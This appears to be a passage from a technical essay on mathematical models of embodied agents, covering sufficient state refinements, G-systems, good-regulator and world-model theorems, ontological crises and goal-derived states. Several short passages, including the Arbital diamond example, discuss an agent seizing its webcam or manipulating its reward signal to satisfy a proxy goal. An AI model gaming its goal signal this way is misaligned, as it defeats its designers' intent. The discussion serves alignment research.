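But the model then describes the agent's habits as well as the world. Suppose the agent always turns after touching a wall. "Touch wall, bump" never occurs, so a model of the stream gives it a probability of 0. A PSR is meant to predict how likely a bump would be if the agent stepped after touching a wall, and that probability is 1. To estimate it, the agent must sometimes step in that situation. It must also know that "step" and "bump" are the two outcomes of one action, so that it can divide the number of bumps by the number of attempts. Ernest's weights are counts without this division, which is partly why it favoured familiar sequences over better ones.

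The EMDP has only one set of interactions, but it avoids this confusion by keeping the intended interaction separate from the enacted one. As in the translation to a POMDP, the intended interaction can serve as the action and the enacted one as the observation. In the corridor this gives nine possible pairs instead of five, because the agent can intend either "step" or "bump" before moving forward, and either "touch wall" or "touch empty" before touching. Intending "bump" has the same results as intending "step", so the extra tests only duplicate columns of the system-dynamics matrix, and its rank is still 3.

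A single alphabet thus doesn't change how many predictions the agent needs. The agent's extra work is to find the duplicate columns, which would let it group its interactions into actions.

Guillermin and Georgeon's criticism of "isolated" perception points to a more substantial difference. It applies to PSRs as much as to POMDPs, but not to Kar and colleagues' agents, because reward affects how those agents group their histories as well as how they act.

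## Agent and environment as coupled systems

How an agent can group its histories depends on what it can sense and do, and therefore on its body. Researchers at the University of Oulu have developed a theory of this dependence. They describe the agent and its environment as two systems of the same mathematical kind, and derive the agent's categories from how the two are coupled.

Weinstein, Sakcak and LaValle (2022), in *An enactivist-inspired mathematical model of cognition*, ask what mathematics even radical enactivists could accept. Radical enactivists deny that basic minds contain representations. Weinstein, Sakcak and LaValle do not argue for this view but adopt it as a starting point, in the form of five tenets:

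- *Embodiment*: brain, body and environment form one system, and nobody can understand its parts in isolation.
- *Groundedness*: the brain does not hold states with content. Only the history of an organism's earlier interactions explains its present ones.
- *Emergence*: the properties that matter for cognition arise when the structures of agent and environment come together.
- *Attunement*: agents differ in their skills and in how they adapt to their environments.
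- *Perception*: perceiving is more than sensing, and arises from skilled activity.

Their basic object is a transition system, which consists of a set $X$ of states, a set $U$ of labels and a relation $T$. The triple $(x,u,y)$ belongs to $T$ if the system can go from state $x$ to state $y$ by a transition with the label $u$. In a sensorimotor system, each label is a pair of a sensation and a motor command, much like one of Georgeon's interactions. Coupling two systems means forming all pairs of their states and keeping only the transitions that both systems allow under the same label:

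$$T_0 * T_1 = \{\,((x_0,x_1),u,(y_0,y_1)) : (x_0,u,y_0) \in T_0 \text{ and } (x_1,u,y_1) \in T_1\,\}$$

In the three-cell corridor, the environment has six states. In state 3E, where the agent faces the east wall, the environment allows any command, but it allows "step" only with the sensation "bump". Suppose the agent has three internal states, A, B and C. It steps in A, steps in B, turns in C and then returns to A, regardless of the sensation. The agent determines the command and the environment determines the sensation, so each of the 18 pairs of agent and environment states has exactly one outgoing transition. From any pair, the coupled system enters the same cycle of six pairs within four interactions. In that cycle, the agent repeats the corridor's best routine, two steps and a turn.

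Weinstein and colleagues call a set of states an *attractor* if a system keeps returning to it, whatever happens. They suggest that an agent is well attuned if coupling it to an environment makes a desirable set of states an attractor. Without the agent's program, the body in the corridor could turn on the spot forever.

### Sufficient labels

Suppose a function $h$ gives each state a label, such as what the agent senses there. The labelling is *sufficient* if the present label and the next action always determine the next label. When each action leads to one definite next state, $\tau(x,u)$, this means that

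$$h(x) = h(y) \;\Rightarrow\; h(\tau(x,u)) = h(\tau(y,u)) \quad \text{for every action } u$$

This definition suits enactivism because it compares sensations only with later sensations, never with facts about the world, so a label does not have to represent anything.

We can try this out by giving the corridor agent a sensor that always registers whether a wall is directly ahead, and letting it only step or turn.

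| States | Label now | Label after a step | Label after a turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3E, 1W | wall | wall | free |
| 2E, 2W | free | wall | free |
| 1E, 3W | free | free | wall |

The labelling is not sufficient, because a step from a "free" state sometimes leads to "wall" and sometimes to "free". It has to be refined, which means dividing some of the groups and merging none. Here "free" must be divided into "one free cell" and "two free cells". A step then leads from "two" to "one", from "one" to "wall" and from "wall" to "wall". A turn exchanges "two" and "wall" and leaves "one" unchanged. The current label and the action now determine the next label, so the refinement is sufficient. It is also minimal, because the two parts of "free" behave differently and cannot be merged again. The three labels describe the same three situations that the core tests distinguished.

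Weinstein and colleagues proved that every labelling has exactly one minimal sufficient refinement, provided that each action leads from each state to exactly one next state. The proof combines all sufficient refinements into one grouping, in which two states share a group if they are connected by a chain of states where each neighbouring pair shares a group in at least one sufficient refinement. Applying the same action to every state in such a chain produces another such chain, so the combined grouping is also sufficient, and no sufficient refinement is coarser. The argument also works for infinite sets of states.

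Uniqueness can fail if an action is unavailable in some states. Suppose states 0, 1 and 2 share a label, an action leads from 0 and 2 to states with different labels, and the action is impossible in 1. States 0 and 2 must then be in different groups, but 1 can be grouped with either. In such systems, deciding whether a sufficient refinement with a given number of groups exists is also computationally hard.

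Weinstein and colleagues use the theorem to give a precise meaning to the claim that agents bring forth different worlds. Two agents live on a row of five squares, and both can smell when they are at an end. One shuffles left or right without turning, so it has five possible states. The other turns round or walks forward, so it has ten (five squares times two headings). The minimal sufficient refinement has five groups for each agent, but the shuffling agent's groups are the five squares, while the walking agent's are the five possible distances to the end it is facing. The left and right ends therefore differ for the shuffling agent but not for the walking agent, although the row and the sense of smell are the same.

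This is probably the clearest mathematical illustration of enaction in the literature. It also shows that enaction requires giving up little, since Weinstein and colleagues grant that the world exists objectively from a "god" perspective. The modeller lists all five or ten states, then computes which ones the agent needs to tell apart. The computation resembles a standard method for reducing a finite automaton, and Rivest and Schapire's tests would separate the same states.

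If a labelling is not sufficient, a longer memory may still make the next label predictable. The labelling's *degree of insufficiency* is the smallest number $n$ for which the last $n$ labels and actions always determine the next label. For the wall sensor in the three-cell corridor, the degree is 2. When the cell ahead is free, the agent may have one free cell ahead or two. If it has just stepped, it has one. If it has just turned, the label before the turn determines which.

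With a fourth cell, the degree becomes infinite. In either middle cell, the agent has one or two free cells ahead, depending on which way it faces, and each turn switches between the two. Even if it turned a thousand times and registered "free" every time, it could not predict whether its next step would bring it up against a wall. Weinstein and colleagues suggest that environments with higher degrees are harder to become attuned to, but here the degree is infinite because the agent can keep turning in place, which a sensible agent would avoid.

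They therefore also apply the measure to an agent coupled to an environment, where only the agent's actual behaviour counts, and use the agent's internal states as labels. An agent that never does anything would be perfectly predictable, so they propose comparing only agents that must, for example, regularly visit certain places to survive. They call this a preliminary notion of attunement. It needs more work because the transition labels already include the sensations. For any deterministic agent, the current internal state, action and sensation determine the next internal state, so every such agent gets an almost perfect score.

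### Finding a refinement by acting

A refinement is easy to compute from a complete table of transitions. Weinstein and colleagues also tried to find one by acting, in a simulated 15-state maze where a mouse turns left or right at three successive junctions and sometimes finds cheese. The mouse starts with two labels, cheese and no cheese, and acts at random while the program records each label, action and next label. If the same label and action have led to different next labels, the program splits the label at random into two halves. It merges two labels again if they have behaved alike often enough.

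In 20 runs, the program found the minimal sufficient refinement after 364 steps on average. Nobody has proved that this method always works, and Weinstein and colleagues expect that it may fail with many more actions.

The mouse is also less independent than it seems. To split a label, the program divides the underlying states of the maze, then checks which state the mouse is in to assign the new label. This is like fitting the mouse with a random new sensor and keeping the sensor if it makes the world more predictable. Experience selects the groups, as claim (b) requires, but the mouse cannot access the states in them on its own. Ernest's contexts, by contrast, came entirely from its own history.

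### How small a robot's brain can be

The same group has applied refinement to the inside of the agent. In *A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains*, Sakcak, Timperi and colleagues (2023) take a robot's sensors and motors as fixed and look for the smallest internal system that can do a given task. *The Limits of Learning and Planning* (2022), a shorter version of this work, calls such a system *minimal sufficient*, meaning that removing anything from it would leave the robot unable to do the task. The states to be grouped are now the robot's possible histories, and the labels come from the task.

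In one example, a robot moves around a ring divided into regions, each with a red gate at one end and a green gate at the other. An observer learns only the colour of each gate the robot crosses, and has to say whether the robot has kept going in the same direction. It has done so exactly when the colours alternate, because crossing the same colour twice in a row means going back through the same gate.

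The answers "yes so far" and "no" are not a sufficient labelling. The answer is yes both after crossing red then green and after crossing red, green, then red, but crossing a green gate next would be a reversal in the first case and progress in the second. The minimal sufficient refinement has four states: nothing crossed yet, last gate red, last gate green, and failed.

If the robot has to keep itself going in the same direction, it can switch between two ways of bouncing around a region. The first lets it through green gates but not red ones, and the second does the opposite. It uses the first after a red gate and the second after a green gate. This takes only three states, because the robot never fails and so needs no failure state. It doesn't need a map, its position or a count of the regions.

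The robot's bouncing motion accomplishes much of the task. Sakcak and colleagues assume that the robot eventually hits every part of each region's boundary, so it finds the right gate without looking for it. They prove only that three states are the minimum for this policy, and a different policy might need more or fewer.

Other tasks require much more. If a robot must find out where it is in an L-shaped corridor of unknown dimensions, its minimal system has to keep track of every combination of position and corridor dimensions that is still possible. This is close to a POMDP's belief state without the probabilities. The amount of internal structure the theory requires therefore depends on the task, and the theory doesn't favour small brains as such.

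### What happens when the body changes

Weinstein, one of the three founders of this theory, criticises its basic model in *G-systems and 4E Cognitive Science* (2025). ("4E" stands for embodied, embedded, enactive and extended approaches to cognition.) Weinstein points out that what roboticists call the "external" state space depends heavily on the agent's body. If the agent is a rigid rod in a plane, the states are all the positions in which the rod could lie. If the agent grows a second rod, attached by a joint, the states become all the positions of the jointed pair. The agent also gains a motor command, and the functions for its movements, sensations and policy all change. Nothing in the model relates the new state space to the old one.

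The same problem arises when an agent moves to a new environment. A camera reacts to light in the same way everywhere, but in the standard model its sensor function is only a table from states to readings, and the table for the old environment does not determine the table for the new one. Likewise, in the row of five squares, the modeller wrote separate state spaces for the shuffling body and the walking body, and would have to write a third for a body that could do both.

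Weinstein's remedy starts from variables instead of whole states. Let $G$ be a set of values with an operation $\bullet$, such as the real numbers with addition. A *G-system* consists of a set $X$ of variables and a rule $\alpha$, which takes a value in $G$ for each variable and returns the next values. Two systems, $(X,\alpha)$ and $(Y,\beta)$, may share some of their variables. In the coupled system, the next value of a variable $z$ is

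$$\gamma(g)(z) = \begin{cases} \alpha(g)(z) & \text{if } z \text{ is only in } X \\ \alpha(g)(z) \bullet \beta(g)(z) & \text{if } z \text{ is in both} \\ \beta(g)(z) & \text{if } z \text{ is only in } Y \end{cases}$$

where $g$ contains the current values and each rule uses only those of its own variables. The agent and environment thus influence each other only through the variables they share, where the operation combines their contributions.

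Weinstein's main example is a set of spheres that obey Newton's laws. Each has a position, mass, velocity, radius and a force acting on it. One sphere is the agent's body. The agent has a hidden variable $b$, its "brain", and applies a force $F$ to this sphere. If the other spheres push it with a force of −3 and the agent applies 5, the total is 2. The environment's rule uses this total to move the sphere, and the agent's rule uses it to update $b$, so the agent can sense that something is pushing against it. The agent could acquire a second sphere or a larger radius without changing the physics. It could also move to a world with more spheres or different laws, as long as forces still combine.

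This connects the old body to the new one, but the connection comes from the physics more than from the definition of a G-system. A G-system has a fixed set of variables, so adding a sphere produces a different G-system, just as adding a rod produced a different state space. The two systems are related because Newton's laws apply to any number of spheres. The modeller must therefore assume a description by positions, masses and forces that covers every body the agent might ever have, whereas the standard model assumes a list of states for one body.

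Weinstein also describes an imaginary animal, the "tetrapus", which is an octopus with fewer arms. A real octopus can squeeze through any hole slightly wider than its beak, the only hard part of its body. The middle of a tetrapus's arm is exactly as thick as its beak. The animal pokes its arms into holes, and when an arm gets far enough through to bend on the other side, a reflex pulls the whole body after it. An arm can bend there only if its thick part has passed through, so the hole is always wide enough. Weinstein says that very little is going on inside the tetrapus, even though it might seem to know that it will fit. The thickness of the arm replaces a calculation about the shape of its body. In another version, the animal leaves an arm in the hole while it feeds and escapes through it when it smells a predator, so the position of the arm replaces a memory of where the hole is.

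### Proofs and plans

Weinstein shows how to rewrite the standard model as a G-system and proves some basic properties of coupling. The tetrapus illustrates what G-systems are for, but Weinstein does not write down a G-system for it. Weinstein also does not define attunement or affordances in terms of G-systems, although these are among the concepts the theory is meant to clarify.

It also proves that a system can split into two parts over one time step but not over two. The proof uses four bits, $b_0$ to $b_3$. One part has access to the first three and the other to the last three, and their contributions are added modulo 2. At each step, $b_1$ becomes the larger of $b_0$ and $b_2$, $b_2$ becomes $b_3$, and the other two bits stay the same. Each new value depends only on bits that one part has. After two steps, however, $b_1$ is the larger of the original $b_0$ and $b_3$. Neither part has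 access to both bits, and adding the parts' contributions can't produce this value.

Weinstein takes this to support the enactivist idea that perception, which lasts hundreds of milliseconds, may not divide into agent and environment even if the millisecond-by-millisecond exchanges do. The support is rather weak, because the example only shows that one part had time to pass a bit to the other, which happens whenever two systems communicate.

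A second theorem is meant to state exactly when a system can be split into two given parts, but the paper has "TBA" in place of a proof. The theorem is false as stated. A counterexample is a system of two variables that exchange values at every step, split into two parts with one variable each. The parts meet the theorem's condition, but neither variable determines its own next value. The firm results of this research are therefore mostly the 2022 and 2023 ones on sufficiency and minimal refinements, and G-systems are still a research programme.

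### Good regulators

Weinstein hesitates to say that the tetrapus knows anything, but several theorems seem to imply that any successful agent must contain a model of its world. The oldest comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and organisms. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates.

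Conant and Ashby's set-up has a system, a regulator that responds to it, and an outcome that depends on both. The regulator succeeds if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. For example, suppose a room starts either cold or hot, and a regulator is to bring it to the same temperature each time. It can heat the room when it is cold and cool it when it is hot. If it has two equally good heaters, it could also toss a coin to choose between them, which would be just as successful but needlessly complicated. Without such complications, the regulator's action is a function of the room's state, and Conant and Ashby count this as a model of the room.

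That is a very weak sense of "model". A regulator that always opens a window also qualifies if doing so always brings the room to the outdoor temperature, even though it would do the same in any room. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, a blog post, notes that people still debate whether the original paper proves what its title claims. The follow-up, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, covers regulators with imperfect knowledge of their environment.

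Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a different theorem that applies to every good regulator. They too describe agent and environment as coupled systems, with sets $X$ and $Y$ of internal and environmental states. An observer chooses a good set $G$ of pairs of states, which may concern the environment, as with a thermostat, or the agent itself, as with body temperature. The agent is a good regulator if $G$ contains a non-empty set $R$ that the coupled system never leaves once it is inside. The observer can then attribute to the agent, in each internal state $x$, the belief that the environment is in one of the states

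$$\psi(x) = \{\,y \in Y : (x,y) \in R\,\}$$

These beliefs change as a rational person's would. When the agent acts and receives a sensation, every environmental state that the old belief included and that is consistent with the sensation leads to a state that the new belief includes, because the system stays in $R$. The new belief may leave out information, but it always includes the environment's true state. The agent also always "believes" that its goal is satisfied, because $R$ lies within $G$. Virgo and colleagues proved that an agent is a good regulator if and only if an observer can attribute such beliefs to it.

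The agent that repeats "step, step, turn" in the three-cell corridor is a good example. Let the good set contain every pair of states in which the agent is not about to bump. The only possible $R$ is then the cycle of six pairs, which gives the beliefs

$$\psi(A) = \{1E, 3W\}, \quad \psi(B) = \{2E, 2W\}, \quad \psi(C) = \{3E, 1W\}$$

In A the agent "believes" that two cells ahead are free, in B that one is, and in C that it is facing a wall. These are the three groups of the minimal sufficient refinement. Yet this agent ignores its sensations, and its beliefs are true only because it started in the right place. If someone moved it, its beliefs could become false until bumping into walls brought it back into the cycle.

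Some models are even more trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has a single internal state and holds a door open just by being there. An observer can attribute a belief to it, but the belief never changes. A detective who eliminates suspects one by one is at the other extreme. Most interesting agents lie between the two, and Virgo and colleagues do not yet have a measure of how trivial a model is. Their theorem also covers only deterministic systems in discrete time.

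The observer has to choose the agent's boundary, its goal and the set $R$ that explains its success. Virgo and colleagues mention that enactivists might prefer to derive the goal from the organism, for example by having the good set contain all states in which the organism still exists. An organism that maintained itself would then have a model of its environment, even though it regulated only itself.

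### Competence at many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) reaches a stronger conclusion from a stronger assumption. The environment is an MDP without rewards, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching 3E and then 1W, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent is given a goal and chooses its actions based on it. It counts as competent if, for every goal with up to $n$ successive subgoals, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

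Anyone with access to such an agent's policy can work out the environment's transition probabilities $P$ approximately. The error of the estimate $\hat P$ is at most

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method infers the probability of a transition from the agent's choices between goals. In the slippery corridor, a step from 1E succeeds with probability 0.9. The agent may choose between two goals, both of which require it to try this step 100 times. The first requires at most $k$ successes, and the second requires more than $k$. An agent that always picks the likelier goal will switch from the second to the first when $k$ reaches 90, so the switch reveals the probability. For $P = 0.9$ and goals with up to 101 subgoals, the formula gives a maximum error of about 0.04 for a perfect agent and 0.06 for one that succeeds half as often.

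Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not strictly apply to them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

They also proved that the conclusion does not hold for agents that care only about the next state. Such an agent can choose perfectly without its policy revealing anything about the transition probabilities. For example, it can know that a step is the best way to reach 2E without knowing how often the step works.

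The theorem covers only environments that the agent fully observes. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partially observed environments.

| | 1970 theorem | Theorem for embodied agents | World-model theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| States of the environment | A fixed set | A fixed set, which the agent need not observe | A fixed finite set, which the agent observes |
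| What the agent must do | Make the outcome as predictable as possible, as simply as possible | Keep itself and the environment within a good set | Do nearly as well as possible at many goals with several steps |
| What counts as a model | Actions that are a function of the system's state | Beliefs that an observer can consistently attribute | Transition probabilities that anyone can compute from the policy |

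These are very different things to call a model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes the term as "surprisingly ambiguous" in current AI research too, where some people even apply it to a policy.

### The anti-representational reply

An enactivist can accept all three theorems and still deny that the agents represent anything. The beliefs in the theorem for embodied agents belong to the observer as much as to the agent, and Virgo and colleagues say that the models in it arise from the dynamics and do not explain them. Richens and colleagues say that a policy may encode a world model without the agent using it to plan, and they make no claims about what the agent knows. When an internal state regularly coincides with a state of the environment, Weinstein and colleagues call this co-occurrence, not representation. To show that the internal state represents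 something, one would also need a theory of content, and Thompson and Piccinini could not agree on one.

Some go further and argue that an agent needs no model because it can use the world itself. Richens and colleagues trace this idea to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who proposed that the world is its own best model. The idea is convincing for an agent with a single task, such as the tetrapus at its hole or the robot among the gates. The world-model theorem doesn't contradict the idea in these cases, because the theorem applies only to agents that are competent at many goals.

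The argument fails for those agents. The method for recovering the transition probabilities uses only the agent's policy, so the information must be in the agent. Part of it could be in the agent's body, as it is in the thickness of the tetrapus's arm. An enactivist may prefer to call this information skill, but it is still enough to simulate the environment.

A better enactivist reply is that each theorem takes its list of states from the theorist. In the world-model theorem, these states appear in what the agent sees, in its goals and in the resulting model, so the method can't discover categories that aren't already on the list. Histories can't replace these states, because there are infinitely many histories and an agent never returns to an earlier one. The groups from the minimal sufficient refinement could, because there are only three and the corridor agent can get from each to any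 other. If the agent could tell which group it was in and were competent at goals stated in terms of these groups, its policy would encode how "wall", "one free cell" and "two free cells" follow one another, but nothing about east and west.

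## Goals without a description of the world

Categories such as "wall" and "two free cells" may be enough for an agent to navigate the corridor, but they cannot express every goal a designer might have, such as standing at the east end. In an MDP, the designer can write this goal as a reward on the listed states. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the usual picture, in which a utility function assigns a number to every possible course of events, the model of the world stays fixed, and only the agent's beliefs change. An agent that revises its own states doesn't fit this picture. If it discards the states its designer used to write the goal, it can no longer use the goal to determine which outcomes to prefer.

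*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) uses the term "ontological crisis" for the problem an agent faces when it adopts a new model of the world but its goal was defined in terms of the old one. Suppose an agent knows only classical physics, and its goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms, and it is unclear how the goal applies.

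### Translating a goal into a new model

De Blanc proposes a method for models with finitely many hidden states. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ gives the probabilities of the next state, and a matrix $A$ gives the probability of each sensation in each state. The old model $O_0$ and the new model $O_1$ share the same actions and sensations. The method looks for a map $\phi$ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it might correspond to:

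$$U_1(s_1) = \sum_{s_0 \in O_0} \phi(s_0 \mid s_1)\,U(s_0)$$

To find $\phi$, de Blanc adds a second map $\phi'$ from old states to new ones and asks that each model be able to imitate the other. For example, the agent can translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, and translate the result back. The prediction should be close to the new model's own. The method chooses the two maps to minimise

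$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi' T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \phi') + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi')$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, added up over all states. When a model is certain of an outcome, $D$ is minus the logarithm of the probability the translation assigns to that outcome.

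In De Blanc's example, an agent moves left or right along a corridor of four cells. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. The agent then learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. The table shows the best result of ten runs, and the last column shows the result of applying the same map to a different goal.

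| New cell | Corresponding old cell | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is old cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent's goal is still to stand at the right end, as it should be, but the translation is far from perfect. Moving right from new cell 2 leads to new cell 3, but the translated prediction gives cell 3 a probability of only 0.28 and cell 4 a higher one. The old model has too few cells to get every such prediction right.

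The example is also easy because the right end has its own sensation. The designer could have made the goal "see the right end", which needs no translation. The method fails in the three-cell corridor, where both ends feel the same. Every map has a mirror image with the same score, so a goal of standing at the east end could become a goal of standing at the west end. De Blanc requires that the names of states make no difference, so calling one end "east" doesn't distinguish it from the other.

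De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors or motors change. The general problem remains unsolved. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) raises the question of how a system that learns human preferences could handle a change in the definition of the world's state.

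*Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which a concept in an old theory must have a counterpart in a new one. The concept must account for whatever connects certain parts of the world, and any one of those parts must be enough to work it out. Temperature roughly qualifies, because a thermometer gives the same reading in either half of a room, and once you know the temperature, details of the air in one half tell you little more about the other. A temperature goal may therefore survive the change to quantum physics better than de Blanc's example suggests. But the guarantee covers only parts of the world that the old theory predicted correctly, and the agent still has to find the matching concept.

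### Making diamonds

*Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, asks how to write a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, given unlimited computing power. Even if the goal seems as precise as maximizing the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, the programmers may not know what carbon atoms ultimately consist of, or how the program represents them.

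The second difficulty rules out AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter that considers every computable explanation of its sensory input. Each explanation is a program that predicts the input, and there is no general rule for looking inside an arbitrary program and counting the diamonds it represents, so the designer can define a goal only in terms of the input. If the goal is to see diamonds through a webcam, the agent can achieve it by taking control of the webcam and showing itself pictures of diamonds.

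Arbital then considers an agent whose hypotheses all describe worlds of classical atoms, so that its utility function can count carbon atoms directly. In the real universe, this agent would find evidence of quantum physics. The simplest explanation its hypotheses allow would be a gigantic computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls what the agent sees. The agent would try to make diamonds in the imagined universe outside the computer and would place no value on diamonds we would recognise.

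A sensible agent would conclude that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and offers no formula for it. De Blanc's method is a candidate for small models, but it would decide some questions of value by accident. For example, carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon and forms the same bonds, but it slowly decays into nitrogen. The method would match it to whichever atom in the old model best predicts its behaviour, probably carbon, whether or not the designer wanted diamonds made of carbon-14.

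Arbital's main suggestion is to limit the agent to explanations with a readable causal structure. The designer could then specify diamonds as whatever causes pictures of diamonds, or as objects whose parts fit a certain description, and the agent could search each new model for a match. It could also ask its programmers about doubtful cases, but it would have to identify them in the new model too.

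A commenter on the article argues that the problem comes largely from writing the goal by hand. An agent that had learned from perception what "programmer" refers to could relearn it the same way after a change in physics. This is a good objection to the example, but the difficulty remains. The commenter agrees that it is hard to make an agent care about things in the real world, and a relearned concept may not refer to the same things as before.

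### Valences as goals

A designer can avoid translation by defining the goal on something that stays the same when the agent's model changes. De Blanc notes that an agent's possible sequences of percepts meet this requirement. The interactions to which Georgeon's agents attach valences also meet it. If the corridor agent decides that there are four cells instead of three, or stops thinking in terms of cells, a successful step is still worth 5. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) takes a similar approach for an agent that revises its model of cause and effect. Utility is one of the model's variables, and the paper describes it as reasonable to assume that the agent can always observe its utility.

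De Blanc finds goals of this kind unsatisfactory. Designers usually care about changes in the environment. Any signal that reaches the agent is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may learn to manipulate the signal.

A valence can be far from what its designer had in mind. When Georgeon and Ritter gave turning a positive valence, for example, Ernest learned to spin in place forever. Ernest's learning may be partly at fault. If a step is still worth 5 and a turn is worth $v$, the cycle of two steps and a turn averages $(10+v)/3$ per interaction, which beats spinning when $v$ is below 5. With $v = 1$, spinning earns 1 per interaction and the cycle earns 3.67, so a better learner would keep moving. But if $v$ were above 5, even a perfect learner would spin, because spinning would best satisfy the goal it was given.

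The food-seeking agent in the IDEAL Course values the taste of food, so a sweet object with no nourishment would satisfy it just as well, and so would a faulty taste sensor that stayed on. Norms based on self-maintenance could distinguish real food from these substitutes, because only real food sustains a body, but a designer couldn't use such norms to make an agent seek diamonds. The IDEAL Course accepts that a designer can hardly program its agent to do a particular task and has to train it instead, because nothing in the agent directly represents the state of the environment.

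This may not be a defect in a model of an animal. Georgeon and Ritter cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's suggestion that people find cake sweet because they eat it, not the other way around. On that view, a liking is a tendency to behave in a certain way and doesn't have to be about anything else. But someone who wants diamonds needs a goal that is about diamonds.

Learned object categories close part of the gap. The simulated shark pursues fish it remembers but cannot see, so its behaviour is directed at something beyond its present sensations. But it values a fish only because it values eating. Anything that produced the same interaction when bitten would be equally valuable to it, and it has no reason to value a fish it will never reach.

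The designer could attach value to the category itself, so that the agent would want there to be fish, or diamonds, whether or not it interacted with them. The goal could then concern the world, but the agent would have to translate it whenever the category changed, which brings back the ontological crisis. Suppose a robot classes any clear stone that scratches glass as diamond. It then gets a better instrument, discovers two kinds of stone among its diamonds and divides the category. Its goal does not determine whether the robot should value one kind or both.

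### States derived from goals

Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, derive an agent's states from its goal, reversing the usual order. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, trace the idea to Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who argued that people group things under a concept because the things serve the same purpose. For example, various objects are all cups to someone who wants to drink. Likewise, if you only want to walk to the park, six routes there are equivalent and form one state. If you also want coffee on the way, they divide into two states, the routes that pass the café and those that don't.

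Formally, an experience is simply a history. Let $\Delta(\mathcal{H})$ be the set of probability distributions over the set $\mathcal{H}$ of all finite histories. A goal $g$ is a preference relation on these distributions, where $P \succeq_g Q$ means that $P$ is at least as good as $Q$. If each is at least as good as the other, they are equivalent, written $P \sim_g Q$. The states are the classes of equivalent distributions:

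$$\mathcal{S}_g = \Delta(\mathcal{H})/\!\sim_g$$

Amir and colleagues call them telic states, from the Greek word for end or purpose. In a given environment, each policy produces one distribution over experiences, so each policy also falls into a telic state.

One way to specify a goal is to choose a set $\Phi$ of desirable experiences and prefer whatever makes them more likely. Because an agent cannot notice tiny differences, Amir and colleagues treat two distributions as equivalent if their probabilities of $\Phi$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$. Taken literally, this rule doesn't produce equivalence classes, because it isn't transitive. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, probabilities of 0.50 and 0.58 are equivalent, and so are 0.58 and 0.66, but 0.50 and 0.66 are not.

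The main example avoids this problem by using fixed boundaries. In Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin (2024), *Learning telic-controllable state representations*, an agent starts at position 0 on a line and takes 30 random steps. It wants to finish in region $R$, from 1 to 3, and not in region $L$, from −3 to −1. Its policy sets the average and the standard deviation of its steps. A policy belongs to the good state if it makes $R$ more likely than $L$ by at least 0.1, to the bad state if the reverse is true, and otherwise to a neutral state. Their formula gives these results for three policies:

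| Average step | Standard deviation | Chance of $R$ | Chance of $L$ | Difference | Telic state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0 | Neutral |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.143 | 0.096 | 0.047 | Neutral |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.267 | 0.058 | 0.210 | Good |

The first two policies finish at different places on average, but the goal treats them alike.

Amir and colleagues also limit each change in the agent's policy to a divergence of 1 bit per step. If a telic state is out of reach, their algorithm adds an intermediate state and ranks it between the agent's present state and the distant one. The algorithm thus changes the goal to suit the agent's abilities. By their formulas, moving the centre of $R$ from 2 to 2.5 does not make an intermediate state necessary, although they report that it does. The third policy in the table still favours $R$ by 0.22 and is only about 0.47 bits per step from the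 starting policy, the first in the table.

The 2023 study applied the framework to rats that smelled an odour and then chose between two wells, which differed in how much sugary liquid they delivered and how soon. Amir, Niv and Langdon scored each rat's experience by a weighted sum of three differences: large minus small amounts, short minus long delays, and right minus left choices. They then looked for the weights, with squares adding up to 1, that gave each rat the highest score per trial. The weights on amount and delay were significantly larger than for simulated rats that chose at random. This is reasonable evidence of what the rats preferred, but not that they represented their situation in telic states, because the best weights are each rat's average differences, rescaled.

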